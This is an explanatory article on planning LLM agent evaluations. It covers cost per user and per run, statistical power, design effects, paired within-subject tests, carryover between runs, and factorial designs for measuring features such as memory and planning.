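# Choosing the number of users in LLM agent evaluations: inference cost, statistical power and within-subject factorial designs

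## Evaluation users, what they cost, and what statistical power means

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to work through a task in several steps, often with tools such as a search engine or a customer database. Many agents act for a particular person. A recommender, for example, ranks products for one shopper, and an assistant may draw on what one user told it last month. To test such an agent, researchers run it for a sample of users, often between 50 and 500, and average the scores. A larger sample costs more in model calls but can reliably detect smaller differences between two versions of the agent. Researchers can choose the sample size using long-established statistics from experimental design in other sciences, but they now also have to account for the price of model calls and for users that may themselves be language models.

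### Three kinds of evaluation user

An evaluation user is one person, logged user history or simulated persona on whose behalf researchers run and score an agent.

When the user is a logged history, the evaluation relies only on a record of a person's past choices. *AMEM4Rec* (Nguyen, Kieu and Le, 2026) tested a recommender with a memory in this way, on Amazon purchases and news reading. It removed the last item from each user's history, mixed it with 19 other items from the dataset, and had the agent rank all 20. The closer the removed item came to the top, the higher the score. *RouteRec* (2026) has a similar set-up, with 500 users and one recommendation request per user. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) held out survey answers instead. It sampled 500 members of a Dutch survey panel for each of two prediction tasks,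 gave language models information about them from before 2023, and scored the models on answers that the same people gave later.

A simulated persona is a language model playing a user from a description. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each persona a private card of traits and needs, which the assistant under test never receives, and uses the same task with several personas. For example, one patient might need medical terms explained, while another wants the reasoning behind each question. Unlike a log, a persona can reply, so it suits tests of agents that hold conversations.

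Live participants are the most realistic evaluation users and the hardest to recruit. In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026), 15 people exported their own records from services such as Amazon and Google and ran agents on them. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer in τ-bench. This benchmark has 165 airline and retail service tasks, and a language model normally plays the customer. The simulators were too cooperative, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to human users, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7, and using a larger sample of personas does not narrow that gap.

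### Why the user is the unit

A team that finds a benefit from memory in a test of 200 users usually wants to draw a conclusion about users outside the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger unseen population of questions. For an agent that serves people, the corresponding sample is of users. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the product-side reason, which is that such an agent has to be useful to the individual over time as well as correct on the task.

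One user may produce dozens of scored responses, and these resemble one another because a user with a thin or confusing history is hard to serve every time. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes the unit of observation, a single response, from the unit of analysis, the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. It compares this to a reading experiment, where one participant who reads 40 sentences yields 40 observations but still counts as one participant. Treating the 40 observations as independent participants is pseudoreplication, which makes results look more precise than they are.

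Survey statisticians measure the loss of precision from correlated responses with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language-model evaluation. If each user supplies m responses and any two responses from the same user have correlation r, the variance of the average is 1 + r(m − 1) times what it would be with independent responses. LoCoMo, a popular test of agent memory, has 1,540 questions in common use, but they concern only ten long conversations, about 154 questions each. Even with r at only 0.05 (an assumed value), the design effect is 8.65, and the 1,540 questions carry about as much information as 178 independent ones.

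Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, were right to compute their confidence intervals on LoCoMo by resampling whole conversations, but ten conversations is still very few. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the standard correction understates the error when there are fewer than about 50 clusters, and resampling ten conversations probably has the same weakness. Miller found that on one reading-comprehension benchmark, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one that ignored clusters.

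The same mistake is easy to make with persona studies. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports 228 conversations per model, from 38 topics, two categories and three personas. That covers a fair number of topics, but the sample of users is just the three personas.

### The cost equation

The cost of an evaluation follows from a short formula:

total cost = users × (set-up cost + conditions × runs per condition × cost per run) + grading

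A condition is one version of the agent or its setting, such as the agent with memory turned on. A run is one execution of the agent for one user under one condition. The set-up cost is what researchers pay once per user, for instance to build a profile or fill a memory store, however many runs follow.

Set-up can cost far more than the runs. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) uses an equation of the same form for a single user of a memory system, adding a one-time writing cost to a reading cost for each query. Across 500 conversations of about 100,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), writing cost $0.0435 per conversation and reading cost $0.0013 per query, so one set-up cost about as much as 33 queries. The more elaborate memory of Fu and colleagues cost $118.85 to build for the ten LoCoMo conversations, or nearly $12 each, compared with about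 $0.07 per question.

The set-up cost is incurred once only if the conditions share the same memory. When Fu and colleagues switched off parts of their own system, every condition reused the same finished memory. But when they compared their system with rival memory methods, each method had to build its own, so the set-up cost is also multiplied by the number of conditions.

Grading is cheap if a script can check the answer against a held-out item, but its cost varies when a language model is the judge. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, the judge accounted for under 5% of a bill of $24 to $46 per model, while the simulated user accounted for between 35% and 78%, depending on how expensive the tested assistant was. A persona therefore has a running cost that a logged history lacks. Grading costs much more in PaperBench, in which agents replicate machine-learning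 papers. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, puts the agent's work at about $400 per paper and the grading at $66 with a small judge model or $830 with a larger one.

### What a run costs

The best public data on agent costs come from benchmarks of tasks rather than users, but their costs per run are still relevant to user evaluations. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 per run. Costs varied widely around that average. One pass over the cheapest benchmark cost $13 on average across models, while one pass over the most expensive, the web-navigation benchmark Online Mind2Web, cost more than $450. Prices per token differed by a factor of 150 or more between the cheapest and most expensive models. Costs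 also depended on the software used to run the model. On Online Mind2Web, two combinations of model and software cost $171 and $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues left one expensive model out of that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

In April 2026 the EvalEval article collected such figures across benchmarks. The last column below divides each price by the number of tasks.

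| Benchmark | One evaluation | Cost of one evaluation | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19 to $77 | $0.002 to $0.75 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 web tasks | $5 to $1,610 | $0.02 to $5.40 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 papers to reproduce | $2 to $510 | $0.04 to $11 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software issues | $4 to $1,600 | $0.08 to $32 |
| PaperBench | 20 papers to replicate | about $9,500 | about $475 |

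The airline part of τ-bench, the entry closest to an agent that serves users, costs between $0.31 and $180 per pass. All these prices are for running each task once. Running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000 by the article's estimate, and the shortcuts that shrink question-and-answer benchmarks a hundredfold save far less on agent benchmarks. Evaluations are still expensive with newer models. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives prices for three frontier models. A single pass over one software benchmark costs several hundred dollars, and a pass over another costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive model.

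Recommenders and chat assistants are usually among the cheaper agents to evaluate. The persuasion conversations above cost between $0.11 and $0.20 each. Even so, *Seeing and Reflecting* (2026), a study of recommender agents, limited its sample to 100 users per dataset because of fees.

### A running example

All planning arithmetic from here on uses an invented test. A team has an assistant with two optional features, memory and planning, and wants to know what each contributes. Each feature is on or off, which gives four conditions. Scores run from 0 to 1. Set-up costs $0.80 per user, each run costs $0.10, and a script grades the runs for free. The team wants to detect an effect of 0.05 with 80% power in a two-sided 5% test. The numbers below will illustrate these terms.

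Users' scores vary for three reasons. Some people are easier to serve than others whatever the agent's settings, and this stable user variance is 0.030. People also respond differently to the conditions, since memory helps a user with a long history more than a newcomer, and this user-by-condition variance is 0.004. The same agent can also give the same user a good answer on one run and a poor one on the next, and this run noise has a variance of 0.016. A single score is the average for its condition plus an independent deviation from each source, so its total variance is 0.030 + 0.004 + 0.016 = 0.050.

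### Standard error, power and the minimum detectable effect

The standard error measures how far a sample's average typically lies from the average of all the users it represents. For independent users, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of users. A false positive occurs when a test shows a difference that does not exist; a 5% test allows this in one of twenty cases where there is no difference. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true effect that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%.

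Suppose that, before comparing conditions, the team runs the plain agent, with both features off, once for each of 100 users and tests whether the average score differs from a fixed pass mark of 0.60. The standard error is √(0.050/100), about 0.022. In a two-sided 5% test, the difference is significant when the sample average lies more than 1.96 standard errors, or 0.044, from the pass mark. If the agent's true average is 0.65, about 61% of sample averages land above 0.644. The power is therefore 61%, and the team would miss a real effect of 0.05 about four times in ten.

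For 80% power, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors above the significance threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, or 0.063 with 100 users. An MDE of 0.05 requires 157 users.

Small samples also distort significant estimates. With 50 users, power falls to 35% and the significance threshold rises to 0.062. This threshold is larger than the true effect, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the effect.

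Halving the standard error takes four times as many users. Individual deviations partly cancel when added, so the sum of n of them grows only as √n, and dividing by n to get the average leaves an error proportional to 1/√n. With 400 users, the standard error is 0.011 and the MDE is 0.031. Cost grows in proportion to n, so at $0.90 per user for one condition, going from 100 to 400 users raises it from $90 to $360.

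In one of Miller's worked examples comparing two models, 198 questions give a minimum detectable effect of 13.2 percentage points, with right-or-wrong scores, one answer per question and assumed but plausible variances. In another, with less noisy scores, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. If scores vary across users even roughly as they do across questions, many samples in the usual range of 50 to 500 users can detect only large effects.

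### Who gets which condition

When the team compares conditions, the standard error depends on how it assigns users to them. In a between-subject design, each user sees only one condition, so the team compares different groups of users. In a within-subject design, every user goes through every condition, so the team can compare each user's scores across conditions.

A factorial design tests all combinations of the levels of two or more factors. The running example is a 2×2 factorial in which memory and planning are each on or off, giving four combinations, or cells. The main effect of memory is the effect of switching it on, averaged over planning on and planning off. The interaction is the amount by which memory's effect changes when planning is switched on.

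A factorial design can be within-subject or between-subject, and the cost equation gives a different total for each. In a within-subject design, one user goes through all four cells, which costs $0.80 + 4 × $0.10 = $1.20. In a between-subject design, each user goes through one cell and costs $0.90, so the same four runs take four users and cost $3.60.

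## Theory: why testing the same users under every condition needs fewer users

The $1.20 and $3.60 above pay for the same number of runs. A within-subject design also needs fewer runs to detect an effect, because comparing each user's scores across conditions removes the differences between users. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) gives a small example from a field experiment on sports cards, in which men and women asked the same six dealers for a price. The women's average price was $1.67 above the men's when only each dealer's first offer was counted, and $10 above when both offers were counted. The first comparison uses three dealers for the women and the other three for the men, so it mixes the effect of the buyer's sex with price differences between dealers.

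The same reasoning applies to two of the conditions in the running example, memory on and memory off, with planning off in both.

### Separate users

In a between-subject test, the team runs the agent with memory for one random group of n users and without memory for another. The average of each group has a variance equal to the variance of a single score divided by n. The groups are independent, so the variance of the difference between them is the sum of the two. Liu and McCoy (2020), in *An Evaluation Framework for Personalization Strategy Experiment Designs*, use this form for online experiments:

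variance of the difference = σ²(A)/n(A) + σ²(B)/n(B)

Here σ² is the variance of a single score in group A or B. If the groups have the same size and the same variance, the sum is 2σ²/n. The MDE is 2.80 times the square root of this. Setting the MDE equal to the target effect δ and solving for n gives:

users per group = 7.85 × 2σ²/δ²

The 7.85 is the square of the unrounded value of 2.80. In the running example, σ² is 0.050 and δ is 0.05, so the team needs 7.85 × 0.100/0.0025 = 314 users per group. That makes 628 users in total and, with one run each, 628 runs.

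The formula assumes that users are assigned to groups at random. Liu and McCoy point out that users often qualify for a personalization strategy through their own behaviour, and people who qualify for different strategies are not comparable. A team that enabled memory for users with long histories but not for newcomers would have this problem.

### The same users

In a within-subject test, the team subtracts each user's score without memory from the same user's score with memory, then averages the differences. A user who is easy to serve scores high both times, so the stable part of the score cancels. The other two parts remain because they take a new value in each condition.

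| Source of variance | In the difference between two users | In the difference between one user's two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stable user variance | 2 × 0.030 = 0.060 | 0 |
| User-by-condition variance | 2 × 0.004 = 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Run noise | 2 × 0.016 = 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Total | 0.100 | 0.040 |

The team therefore needs 7.85 × 0.040/0.0025 = 126 users. Each goes through both conditions, which makes 252 runs.

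In general, the reduction depends on the within-user correlation ρ, the correlation between the same users' scores under two conditions. The variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If both variances equal σ², this is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is the between-subject variance, 2σ², multiplied by (1 − ρ). In the running example, the two scores share only the stable user variance, so ρ = 0.030/0.050 = 0.6, and 314 × 0.4 gives the 126 users.

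The team gets this benefit only if it analyses each user's difference between conditions. Suppose it tests the same 126 users under both conditions but applies the standard error for two separate groups. The average difference is as precise as before, but the significance threshold rises from 0.035 to 0.055, above the true effect of 0.05, so power falls from 80% to about 38%.

### Saving users and saving runs

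Lakens (2016), in *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs*, gives the textbook formula for the total number of participants:

N(within) = N(between) × (1 − ρ)/2

The formula divides by two because each user supplies two scores. With ρ at zero, 64 users can replace 128, but the test still takes 128 runs, one for each score. Only the factor (1 − ρ) reduces the number of runs. In the running example, the within-subject test therefore needs 20% as many users and 40% as many runs.

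Planners often mix up the two factors. Calculators for two-group tests often return the number of users per group, here 314, which the planner should multiply by (1 − ρ). The factor (1 − ρ)/2 applies to the total of 628. Applying it to the per-group number gives 63 users, half the number required.

How much money the design saves depends on what the money buys. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, noted that the economy is greatest when each subject costs a lot compared with each treatment. For an agent, the subject's cost is the set-up and the treatment's cost is the run. These are the totals for the running example and two variations on it:

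| Set-up | Between-subject, 628 users | Within-subject, 126 users | Within as a share of between |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 once per user | $565.20 | $126.00 | 22% |
| None | $62.80 | $25.20 | 40% |
| $0.80 for every condition | $565.20 | $226.80 | 40% |

The last row applies to rival memory systems, which cannot share one set-up. In that case, reusing users saves set-up only by reducing the number of runs.

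All three rows assume that the two conditions cost the same to run. *Maximin Efficiencies under Treatment-Dependent Costs and Outcome Variances* compares clinical trials in which each patient receives both treatments with trials in which each patient receives only one. If the treatments are equally expensive, giving each patient both is the most efficient design when the correlation between a patient's outcomes is about 0.15 or higher. The same holds if one treatment and its measurement cost less than everything else spent on a patient. In other cases, separate groups can be cheaper because researchers can put more patients in the group with the cheaper treatment.

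Agent evaluations can fall into that second category, since model prices differ by a factor of 100 or more. Suppose there is no set-up cost and one condition's model costs 100 times as much per run as the other's. For a given precision, a between-subject test is cheapest when the cheaper model gets ten times as many users. A within-subject test has to run both models for every user, so it costs less than the between-subject test only if ρ is above about 0.40.

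### How large the correlation is in practice

Most measurements of ρ for language models come from benchmark questions rather than users. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. If users' scores under different conditions were correlated to the same degree, a within-subject design would need 30% to 70% as many runs as a between-subject design, and 15% to 35% as many users.

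*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checked the theory on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions per model as the paired test. The ratios ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 and closely followed 1/(1 − ρ), so the median corresponds to a ρ of about 0.53. Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power.

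Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar figure from more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about equal to the variance of one model's scores, σ². Since the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), this implies a ρ of about 0.5.

Pairing reduces the MDE proportionally less than it reduces the required sample size, because the MDE depends on the square root of the variance. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) compared 58 models on 80 shared items and found by simulation that pairing lowered the smallest detectable gap by 41%, from 0.069 to about 0.041. Without pairing, the same improvement would have required nearly three times as many items.

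Results from two versions of the same agent probably correlate more strongly than results from two different models, and Wang expects larger gains from pairing when the models are similar. But a feature such as memory may help some users and confuse others, which lowers ρ. None of these studies measured the correlation across users, so a team should estimate it by piloting both conditions with the same few dozen users.

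Without a pilot, the cautious choice is to plan with ρ = 0. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) did this for a planned study of 288 paired starting states for an agent, with three runs of each state per condition, and got an MDE of 8 to 10 percentage points. An earlier draft gave 4 to 5 points, but that figure was withdrawn in the revised plan because it did not follow from the plan's formula. In the running example, if the team planned with ρ = 0 and the same total variance, it would test 314 users under both conditions, about two and a half times as many as it needs.

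### Miller's formulas, with users in place of questions

Miller gives the formulas for two models, A and B, that answer the same questions. They carry over to two conditions and the same users if "question" becomes "user" and "answer" becomes "run". The paired standard error is:

SE = √(variance of the users' differences / n)

Since n counts users, a team with several tasks or runs per user can average the scores into one per condition before subtracting.

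When a team has only the standard errors of the two averages, Miller's second form of the same equation is useful:

SE = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ × SE(A) × SE(B))

With 126 users in the running example, each condition's average has a standard error of 0.0199, and the correlation ρ is 0.6. The standard error of the difference is therefore 0.0178, and 2.80 times that is 0.05, the target effect. Miller recommends that researchers publish the correlation along with the scores, which would also give later teams a value to use in planning.

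The sample-size formula separates run noise from lasting differences:

n = (z(α/2) + z(β))² × (ω² + σ²(A)/K(A) + σ²(B)/K(B)) / δ²

- The two z values are the 1.96 and 0.84 that make up the factor of 2.80, so the squared sum is 7.85.
- ω² is the variance of users' true differences between the conditions, where a user's true score is the average over endlessly many runs. In the running example it is twice the user-by-condition variance, or 0.008.
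- σ² now stands for run noise alone, 0.016 in each condition.
- K is the number of runs per user in each condition.
- δ is the effect to detect.

With one run per condition, the middle bracket is 0.008 + 0.016 + 0.016 = 0.040 and n is again 126. Solving the formula for δ gives the MDE when the number of users is already fixed:

MDE = (z(α/2) + z(β)) × √((ω² + σ²(A)/K(A) + σ²(B)/K(B)) / n)

Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions when there is no run noise and ω² is 1/9, since 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03² = 969. For an agent, that means 969 users who each go through both conditions, almost eight times the 126 in the running example. The smaller target effect and the larger variance each increase the number of users by a factor of 2.8.

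However, the value of 1/9 is a mistake. Miller derives it from two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Evenly spread scores have a variance of 1/12, so ω² should be 2 × 1/12 × (1 − 0.5) = 1/12, and the test needs 727 questions. An ω² of 1/9 would require a correlation of one third. The formula is correct, and the example still shows that detecting a three-point difference takes hundreds of users when true scores vary this much.

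Miller's second case, with 198 questions and right-or-wrong answers, adds run noise of 1/6 for both models and keeps ω² at 1/9. Miller reports that collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the MDE from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. (The formula gives 13.3 and 7.6, or 12.9 and 6.8 with the corrected ω².) Even unlimited answers would lower the MDE only to 6.6 points with Miller's ω², because which model does better still varies from question to question.

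### How run noise lowers the correlation

Run noise is independent from one run to the next, so subtracting two runs adds their noise together. Pairing does nothing about it. It does, however, enter the total variance, and so it lowers ρ:

ρ = stable user variance / (stable user variance + user-by-condition variance + run noise/K)

If the running example had no run noise, ρ would be 0.030/0.034, or 0.88. With one run per condition, noise lowers it to 0.6. If the noise variance doubled to 0.032, ρ would be 0.45. The within-subject test would then need about 226 users instead of 126 (80% more), while the between-subject test would need about 830 instead of 628 (32% more). Noise matters more in the within-subject test because it makes up a larger share of the variance left after differences between users cancel out.

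Scores that are either right or wrong are especially noisy. In Miller's second case, if two models' true scores had a correlation of 0.5, their scores on single answers would have a correlation of only about 0.17. Averaging ten answers per question would raise it to 0.42.

Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show that pairing and averaging reduce different parts of the variance. For two typical models that each score about 50%, an unpaired difference must reach 11 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and so does averaging many answers per problem without pairing. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging requires extra runs, so whether it is better than adding users depends on the set-up cost.

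When ρ is near zero, pairing saves almost no runs. Suppose all users were equally easy to serve, making the stable user variance zero, and the other two variances stayed the same. The within-subject test would still need 126 users and 252 runs, because stable user variance does not affect it. The between-subject test would need 126 users per group, which is also 252 runs. The within-subject design would still halve the set-up cost, but a team using logged histories with no set-up would gain nothing.

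The correlation ρ is negative when users who do best under one condition tend to do worst under the other. The within-subject design then needs more runs than the between-subject design. Lakens considers negative correlations rare in psychology. In agent evaluations, one could occur when comparing an assistant built for experts with one built for beginners.

A within-subject test also produces a difference for every user, which List considers a second advantage because it shows who benefits and who loses. When agents are noisy, identifying these users takes more runs per user. In the running example, a single user's difference has a variance of 0.040, of which only 0.008 reflects a real difference in how users respond to memory, so a user who scored worse with memory on one pair of runs may well do better on the next.

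### Carryover and order effects

The derivation assumes that a user's score under one condition does not depend on whether the other condition came first. This is often false for people, and Greenwald describes three ways it fails. Practice makes people better at the task in whichever condition comes second. Sensitization occurs when people notice what changed between conditions and respond to the contrast. Carryover, in the strict sense, occurs when the effect of one treatment lasts into the measurement of the next, as with a drug still in the blood.

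List describes an experiment by Gneezy in which participants judged a car seller's lie that cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000. Among those who saw only the $250 lie, 36% called it very unfair, compared with 18% of those who saw both. The contrast may likewise lead people who try an assistant with and without memory in the same hour to rate the version without memory more harshly than they would if they had never seen the other.

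Medical researchers deal with this in crossover trials, in which each patient receives two treatments in sequence. In the simplest form, researchers randomly assign half the patients to treatment A and then B, and the other half to B and then A. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that the two orders may not balance each other out. If A is an active drug and B is a placebo, the drug can carry over into the placebo period and make the placebo look effective, but nothing carries over in the opposite order. Researchers usually add a washout period long enough for the first treatment to wear off, but *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease* found that 25% of the trials it reviewed had none.

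An agent avoids the problem if every run starts from the same state. Calling a language model does not change the model, so one call does not affect a second call with a fresh context. Wang contrasts this with human subjects, who cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, and with medical treatments, which doctors cannot undo. The order of the conditions therefore does not matter when the user history is logged and the agent has no lasting memory.

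Carryover returns whenever something persists between runs. An assistant with memory may save notes during the first run and read them in the second. An agent may cancel a booking in a test database that the next condition also uses. Carryover also affects a language model that grades many answers in one conversation. *AMEL* (2026) found that earlier messages in a conversation shifted a model's judgments by a small amount, on average 0.17 standard deviations across 8,387 scores.

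In the running example, suppose the run with memory leaves behind notes that raise the score of a later run without memory by 0.02. Users who start without memory show the full effect of 0.05, but users who start with memory show only 0.03. If half the users take each order, the average is 0.04. The team would need 197 users instead of 126 to detect this smaller effect with 80% power, and its estimate would still be a fifth too low.

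Comparing the two orders can reveal carryover, but this is a between-subject comparison with 63 users in each order and a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of about 0.10. It would almost always miss carryover of 0.02, so a non-significant order effect is poor evidence that the runs were independent.

Removing the cause is safer. The team can save a copy of each user's memory and of any database before the first run, restore both before every later run, and grade each answer in a new conversation. This works like a washout period that takes no time. A simulated persona can also restart from its original description, although it may not behave like the same user in both conditions.

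List names two further requirements that apply to agents even when nothing carries over. Conditions must not differ in when they run. If a provider updates a hosted model after the team has finished the runs without memory, the measured effect of memory will include the effect of the update. Running both conditions for a user at about the same time, with a fixed model version, avoids this. With people, researchers also vary the order of conditions. Four conditions have 24 possible orders, but a Latin square needs only four of them to put every condition once in each position.

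Every user also needs a valid score in every condition. Runs with memory might fail mostly for users with very long histories, for example because the text exceeds the model's context window. Dropping those users would make memory look more reliable than it is, so the team should score a failed run as a failure.

Sometimes the team wants to measure the lasting effect itself, as when an assistant improves over months of use. A live participant cannot go through those months twice from the same starting point, so a study with live participants needs separate groups. With a logged history, the team can make two copies of the user, one with memory that builds up over many sessions and one without, and compare the same user under both conditions.

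## Theory: how factorial designs change the number of users needed

The paired test of memory used the two of the running example's four cells that have planning off. If the team also runs the other two cells, it can measure the effects of both memory and planning with about half as many users.

### The four cells and their contrasts

| Cell | Memory | Planning | Weight for memory | Weight for planning | Weight for interaction |
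|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | off | off | −½ | −½ | +1 |
| b | on | off | +½ | −½ | −1 |
| c | off | on | −½ | +½ | −1 |
| d | on | on | +½ | +½ | +1 |

Each column of weights is a contrast, which means that the weights add up to zero. To estimate an effect, the team multiplies each user's four scores by the weights, adds them up, and averages the results over users. Written out, with a to d for a user's four scores:

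main effect of memory = ½[(b − a) + (d − c)]

main effect of planning = ½[(c − a) + (d − b)]

interaction = (d − c) − (b − a)

In the first formula, b − a is memory's effect with planning off and d − c is its effect with planning on. No weight is zero, so every run helps estimate both main effects. When a team changes one feature at a time, a run with memory alone doesn't help estimate planning's effect.

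This property was central to the statistician Ronald Fisher's case for factorial experiments in agriculture. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, rejected the usual advice to ask nature one question at a time, arguing that nature responds best to a "logical and carefully thought out questionnaire". Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, explained the gain with a trial of crop varieties and fertilizers. If all varieties respond equally to fertilizer, each plot counts twice, once in the comparison of varieties and once in the comparison of fertilizers. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace two further reasons to Fisher. A factorial experiment can reveal interactions, and its conclusions have a wider basis because they come from several settings of the other factors.

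### Sample size for main effects

Because the weights add up to zero, the stable user variance cancels, as it did in the paired test. Each score keeps 0.004 of user-by-condition variance and 0.016 of run noise, or 0.020 in total. A weight of ½ multiplies a score's variance by ¼, so the variance of one user's memory contrast is 4 × ¼ × 0.020 = 0.020. That is half the variance of a single paired difference, and it halves the number of users:

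users = 7.85 × 0.020/0.0025 = 63

The factorial test with 63 users takes 252 runs, the same number as the paired test of memory alone, and it also measures planning with equal precision. A team that changes one feature at a time needs three conditions (neither feature, memory only, and planning only) and must put 126 users through all three, which takes 378 runs. At the running example's prices, the factorial test costs $75.60 and the one-at-a-time test costs $138.60.

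Factorial designs reduce the number of users by the same proportion in between-subject experiments. A factorial experiment can measure both main effects with 628 users spread evenly over the four cells, while three separate groups of 314 require 942.

The figure of 63 holds only if a user's response to memory with planning on is unrelated to their response with planning off. The two may be related, since users with long histories may gain more from memory in both settings. If each user's response is the same in both, averaging over the settings reduces the variance from run noise from 0.032 to 0.016, but leaves the variance from differences in how users respond at 0.008. The contrast then has a variance of 0.024, and the team needs 76 users and 304 runs.

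The gap between the two assumptions widens as the team adds features, because each new feature doubles the number of cells:

| Features | Cells | Users, if responses differ by cell | Users, if responses are stable | Runs, if responses are stable | Runs, one feature at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 63 | 76 | 304 | 378 |
| 3 | 8 | 32 | 51 | 408 | 504 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 38 | 608 | 630 |
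| 5 | 32 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 | 756 |

With stable responses, at least 26 users are needed, however many cells each user goes through. With five features, the full factorial takes more runs than changing one feature at a time, but it costs less ($128 against $176) because it needs fewer set-ups. The smallest numbers of users in the table are also poor guides in practice, because eight users are too few for the normal distribution used in the formula and to represent a varied population.

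A small pilot will not show which assumption is right, so it is safer to plan for 76 users. If responses are stable, a user's memory effects with planning off and with planning on correlate, but only at 0.2, because most of the variation in both is run noise. Detecting that correlation with 80% power takes about 194 users.

### When the main effect is not the effect of interest

Sometimes an effect averaged over the settings of the other factor is not of interest. Yates describes an experiment with nitrogen and potash on peas, with six plots for each of the four combinations. Nitrogen raised the total yield by 47.8 pounds without potash but by only 19.6 pounds with it, so its main effect was 33.7 pounds. A researcher who had tested nitrogen only on plots with potash would have thought it nearly useless. Similarly, a team that tests memory only in an assistant that already plans could underestimate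 how much memory helps without planning.

The opposite error occurs when researchers add each component to a bare baseline. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) trained small language models with different combinations of five design changes. Adding only a gate on the attention layers lowered the model's loss by 0.019, but the gate had almost no effect when averaged over the combinations in the experiment (a rise of 0.002).

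Walwyn and colleagues describe two schools of thought on factorial clinical trials. In one, which follows Fisher and Yates, researchers want to estimate the main effects and the interaction. In the other, they want the effect of each treatment given alone, and use the factorial design to answer two questions with one sample. In ISIS-2, 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks received streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. The investigators wanted the effect of each drug without the other, but they used all the patients to estimate it, assuming that neither drug changes the effect of the other.

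That assumption matters just as much for an agent. Suppose the team will release memory without planning and is unwilling to assume that the two do not interact. Only cells a and b are then relevant. As Yates notes, such a separate effect has √2 times the standard error of a main effect, so the team again needs 126 users. If it wants the effect of each feature alone, changing one feature at a time now takes 378 runs, compared with 504 for the four cells.

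### Why interactions are expensive

The interaction contrast has weights of 1 instead of ½, so its variance is 4 × 0.020 = 0.080, four times that of a main effect. To detect an interaction of 0.05, the team needs 7.85 × 0.080/0.0025 = 252 users, which costs $302. Detecting an interaction of 0.025 takes 1,005 users and costs $1,206. That is sixteen times as many users as the team needs to detect a main effect of 0.05.

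*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018), made the figure of sixteen widely known. Gelman considers an experiment with N people, half of them treated, and compares the treatment's effect in two equally large groups, such as men and women. If σ is the standard deviation of an individual outcome, the main effect has a standard error of 2σ/√N. The interaction is the difference between two effects, each estimated from half the people, so its standard error is 4σ/√N. Gelman then assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. The ratio of the interaction to its standard error is then a quarter of the main effect's ratio, so detecting the interaction with the same power takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

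A team that chooses 63 users to get 80% power for a main effect of 0.05 will have only 10% power for an interaction of 0.025. If it finds a significant interaction in the right direction, the estimate will average about 0.087, more than three times the true value.

The assumption about size is a judgement about typical research, and Gelman's 2023 post of the same title gives cases in which it fails. Converted to the running example, with a main effect of 0.05 throughout, they look like this:

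| Memory's effect with planning off | Memory's effect with planning on | Interaction | Users needed | Multiple of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 | 0.0625 | 0.025 | 1,005 | 16 |
| 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 252 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 63 | 1 |

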